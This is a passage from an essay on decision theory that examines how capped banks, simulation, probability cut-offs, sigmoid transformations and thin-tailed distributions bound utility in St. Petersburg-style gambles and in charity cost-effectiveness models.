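Jeffrey made the practical objection we met earlier, that no bank could cover all the St. Petersburg prizes. Suppose the bank has 2^40 units, or about 1.1 trillion, and hands over everything if the player wins more than that. Each of the first 40 prizes adds one unit to the expectation. The later ones have a combined probability of 1/2^40 and all pay 2^40, so together they add one more. The gamble is therefore worth 41 units. (Cramer's version with the same cap was worth 21 because his prizes were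 half as large.)

The table compares this with a gamble whose prizes grow faster.

| Most the bank can pay | Value if prizes are 2, 4, 8, ... | Value if prizes are 4, 16, 64, ... |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (1,024) | 11 | 94 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 21 | 3,070 |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 41 | about 3.1 million |
| 2^80 (about 10^24) | 81 | about 3.3 trillion |

Even a very rough estimate of the bank's wealth gives a usable price for the standard gamble, but the price of the faster one depends almost entirely on that estimate.

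The player's values are the same in every row. With a bank of 2^40 units, she would give up a guaranteed unit for any chance better than one in 1.1 trillion of winning the whole bank, and with a richer bank she would accept an even smaller chance. She can therefore still accept every argument for unbounded utility, provided that the limit comes from the bank and not from her values.

The bank's limited funds may not limit the prizes in the St. Petersburg game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the player always wins a finite sum, so the bank could raise the money after the coin lands. A central bank could give her a blank cheque and create the money when she filled it in. Jeffrey thought this would cause enough inflation to make the largest prizes worth much less, but Aumann noted that the prizes could be experiences instead of money. The player might also die before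 a long series of tosses ended, but a single dart thrown at a line can replace the coin. She gets the first prize if the dart lands in the first half of the line, the second if it lands in the next quarter, and so on.

Hájek and Nover used limited games to argue that the full gamble is worth any finite price. A game that the bank stops after ten tosses is worth 10 units, one it stops after eleven is worth 11, and so on, and the full gamble is better than all of them.

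Their argument also suggests testing whether a cap is harmless by repeatedly raising it and checking whether the expected utility converges. It converges almost immediately if utility is proportional to a normally distributed quantity. For the St. Petersburg gamble it never converges, so no capped version is a good approximation to the full gamble.

### Averages from simulated plays

The average winnings from any finite number of St. Petersburg plays are finite, although the expectation is infinite, so we can't estimate the expectation by averaging simulated plays, as we usually can for other gambles. *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited* (Gut and Martin-Löf, 2015) states, for the standard gamble, a result William Feller proved in 1945 about how the average grows. As the number of plays, N, increases, the average divided by log₂ N becomes almost certain to be close to 1.

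The typical average per play after N plays is therefore about log₂ N, the number of times we have to double 1 to reach N. That is about 10 for a thousand plays, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. At a billion plays per second, the typical average would take about 40 trillion years to reach 100.

The number of plays acts as a cap because a prize of 2^n comes up only about once in every 2^n plays, so prizes much larger than N usually don't appear in N plays. Berkes, Györfi and Kevei (2015), in *Tail probabilities of St. Petersburg sums, trimmed sums, and their limit*, give a formula for the largest prize, which implies that in 65,536 plays it is between N/2 and 8N about 86% of the time. They also show that if no prize can exceed 2^k, the mean is k/(1 − 2^−k). Setting the cap at N = 65,536 = 2^16 gives a mean of 16.0002, almost exactly log₂ N.

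The cap sometimes fails. *Is there a fair price in St. Petersburg repeated games?* (Paladini, 2020) reports simulations of sets of between 16 and 65,536 plays. In one set of 65,536, the average payout was 528.34 units instead of about 16, because a single game lasted 25 tosses and paid 2^25 units, which added 512 to the average. We should expect a prize at least that large in about one in 256 sets of this size.

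More plays don't remove these jumps. Berkes and colleagues note that if someone played forever, the total divided by N × log₂ N would keep returning close to 1, but would also rise above every level infinitely often. The largest prize so far is enough to cause all this irregularity, since the ratio settles at 1 if we leave that prize out.

A simulated average is therefore a poor guide to the price of a St. Petersburg gamble. Buffon arranged 2,048 games, and the average prize was 9.82 units. Paladini describes a model by Foley in which a casino charging 9.82 units per game would have an 86% chance of losing money over 2,048 games.

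*A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) discusses a proposal to value the gamble at 1 + log₂ N, its average over N plays. It objects that this doesn't solve the problem, because the value still rises without limit as N increases. The objection is correct, and N also has nothing to do with the gamble or with what the player wants. If a ticket costs 15 units, a player who follows the proposal will usually refuse it after simulating a thousand plays and usually buy it after simulating a million.

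Simulation can also hide fanaticism. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^15 people, so it saves 1,000 in expectation. An exact calculation would favour it over a project that saves one person for certain. But if we simulate it a million times, there is only about a one-in-a-million chance that it succeeds in any of the simulations, so we will almost certainly estimate that it saves nobody and choose the certain project instead. If it succeeds in one, we will estimate that it saves a billion people. The modeller can still appeal to the arguments for unbounded utility, but she can't use the model's cautious recommendations to show that unbounded utility leads to sensible choices.

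### A model of charitable projects

A model that the research organisation Rethink Priorities presented in 2023 has both kinds of limit. The model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction by their effect on total welfare, so its formula has no upper limit. It draws 150,000 samples from probability distributions that users can change. By default, it also stops counting after a thousand years and limits the population to what the Earth can support.

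Users can extend the period as far as they like. The model assumes that humans eventually settle other solar systems and spread at a constant speed in every direction, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. If we ignore the time before expansion begins and assume that settled space has the same population density everywhere, making the period ten times longer multiplies the final population by 1,000 and the total years of life by 10,000.

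When users allow a long future, 150,000 samples are too few. The estimated value of preventing extinction switches between positive and negative from one run to the next, partly because projects can cause the disaster they were meant to prevent. Rethink Priorities found that the estimates settle only after billions of samples. Even for less speculative projects, outcomes too rare and extreme to fit on its charts could account for a large share of the expected value.

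With its default settings, the model is bounded by the outcome test, but extreme outcomes can still matter. The model adds up welfare without giving later lives less weight, so someone who uses it can appeal to the equal value of every life. But they would need a separate reason to stop counting welfare after a thousand years. Rethink Priorities chose that limit because the further future is very uncertain, but that uncertainty isn't evidence that nobody will be alive by then.

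### Ignoring improbable outcomes

A probability cut-off instead limits the number of outcomes we consider in each gamble. If we ignore any outcome with a probability below one in 10,000, each gamble has at most 10,000 left. But the remaining outcomes can differ from gamble to gamble, and there is no limit on how good they can be.

An agent with a cut-off is therefore not a fanatic, since no prize is good enough to make her care about a chance of one in 10,001. But she will give up any sure good for a chance of one in 9,999 if the prize is large enough. A bounded utility function doesn't produce this sudden change. Someone whose sure outcome has a utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 turns down both chances if losing has a utility of 0.

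Moving the threshold matters most when prizes grow quickly. Lowering Buffon's threshold from one in 10,000 to one in a million raises the value of the standard St. Petersburg gamble only from 13 to 19 units. But if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, the same change raises the value from 16,382 to over a million.

Someone who ignores probabilities below a cut-off also can't rely on the argument from separability. Separability and stochastic dominance together imply fanaticism, which she rejects, so she has to give up one of the two. She can still say that every life matters equally when outcomes are certain. There are separate arguments for and against ignoring small probabilities, but none of them is an argument for unbounded utility.

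### Squashing utilities to make a program run

Some planning programs treat each action as if it had a certain probability of success and favour actions that are more likely to succeed. Probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1, so a programmer with an unbounded utility function U may first pass it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function such as

s(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U))

The function s(U) rises from 0 towards 1 and equals ½ when U is zero. If the program averages s(U) instead of U, the agent has a bounded utility function, even though this may look like a harmless change of units.

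Suppose one action gives 5 units of utility for certain and another gives an even chance of 0 or 100. The second has a much higher expected utility of 50 units. The table shows what happens if we divide all utilities by some number and then apply the sigmoid.

| Utilities divided by | Average of s for the certain 5 | Average of s for the coin toss | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.750 | Certain 5 |
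| 10 | 0.622 | 0.750 | Coin toss |
| 100 | 0.512 | 0.616 | Coin toss |

The ranking switches when the divisor passes about 4.6. In ordinary expected utility theory, the unit of utility is arbitrary, but here it has the same effect as k in v/(v + k). The choice of zero also affects the ranking. If we subtract 50 from every utility without dividing, the certain action's score falls to almost 0, the coin toss scores 0.5, and the program ranks the toss higher.

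In the first row, the agent is extremely timid. She would not trade the certain 5 units for a gamble between nothing and a prize, however good, unless her chance of winning was at least 98.7%. Her programmer can't defend this choice by saying that every life matters equally or that unaffected people shouldn't influence a decision, because those are arguments for U, and the program no longer maximizes expected U.

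The programmer could avoid the problem by averaging first and then applying the sigmoid. The coin toss then has an average of 50 and the certain action an average of 5. Mathematically, the sigmoid keeps them in that order because it always rises. But in the standard 64-bit format, s(U) rounds to exactly 1 once U is above about 37, so expected utilities of 50 and 500 would both be stored as 1. An exponential function of the average would give them different values, at least until the numbers became too large to store.

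Unlike Jeffrey and Bolker's transformation, which adjusts the probabilities to compensate, the sigmoid changes the agent's preferences.

### Distributions with thin tails

A model's utility formula and its outcomes can both be unbounded while extreme outcomes have almost no effect on its results. Suppose utility is proportional to the number of lives saved and the modeller describes every option with a normal distribution. If we cap results at five standard deviations above the mean, counting anything higher as equal to the cap, the mean falls by about 0.00000005 standard deviations. Moving the cap further out has no noticeable effect on any choice unless two options are almost exactly equal.

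No option in this model offers a tiny chance of an enormous gain, so its author may never notice that she is a fanatic. If someone adds an option with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^15 people, she will value it at 1,000 lives and prefer it to saving 999 people for certain. She can still rely on the arguments for unbounded utility, but she has to accept their consequences when such an option comes up.

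Whether the tail is negligible depends on the utility function as well as the distribution. If utility is e^(6X), where X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half the expected utility comes from values of X above 6, which have a probability of about one in a billion. The same problem arose in our earlier example of someone who counts lives equally but uses a normal distribution for the logarithm of the future population. Both expectations are finite, but a cap at six standard deviations would change them greatly.

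Modellers often choose the normal distribution because it is familiar and easy to use. Rethink Priorities warns that using a distribution can make us falsely confident that we have accounted for our ignorance, when we have only replaced it with something somewhat arbitrary. If a modeller chose thin tails for convenience, she can't conclude from her results that extreme outcomes are unimportant. A leverage penalty also makes extreme outcomes less important by lowering their probabilities, but its supporters at least give a reason for doing so.

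### When the limit is a fact about the world

A model with limited outcomes has a good defence if the limit reflects a fact about the world. Suppose a rescue boat has room for 20 people. Its captain can't save more than 20 people with this boat, but with a larger one she would count each additional life just as much. Her utility function is still unbounded, and it would give different results in a world with larger boats.

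We can't confirm this by watching her use the small boat. Another captain might give no weight to lives after the twentieth, and the two would make the same choices in every rescue involving 20 people or fewer. To tell them apart, we have to ask what they would do with a boat for 40. Suppose they can save 15 people for certain, or take an even chance of saving 40 and otherwise save nobody. The first captain takes the gamble, because it saves 20 people on average. The second prefers to save 15, because he values saving 40 people no more than saving 20, so the gamble is worth only as much to him as saving 10.

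This defence works for a bank with limited money, and for a finite list that includes everything that could happen. It doesn't work for a sigmoid, because the agent would still give very little weight to additional lives in a world where she could save more people. It doesn't work for the number of simulated plays either, since that is a fact about the calculation. It would work for a thousand-year limit only if there were good evidence that people couldn't survive longer than that.

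Even when the limit is real, the author may not know exactly where it is. Suppose she is 99% sure that the bank has 2^40 units, but thinks there is a 1% chance it has 2^80. The standard St. Petersburg gamble is then worth about 41.4 units instead of 41, so her uncertainty hardly matters. But if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, the gamble is worth about 33 billion units instead of 3.1 million, and almost all of that comes from the 1% chance of the richer bank. The richer bank would contribute more than the one she expects unless she thought its probability was below about one in a million.
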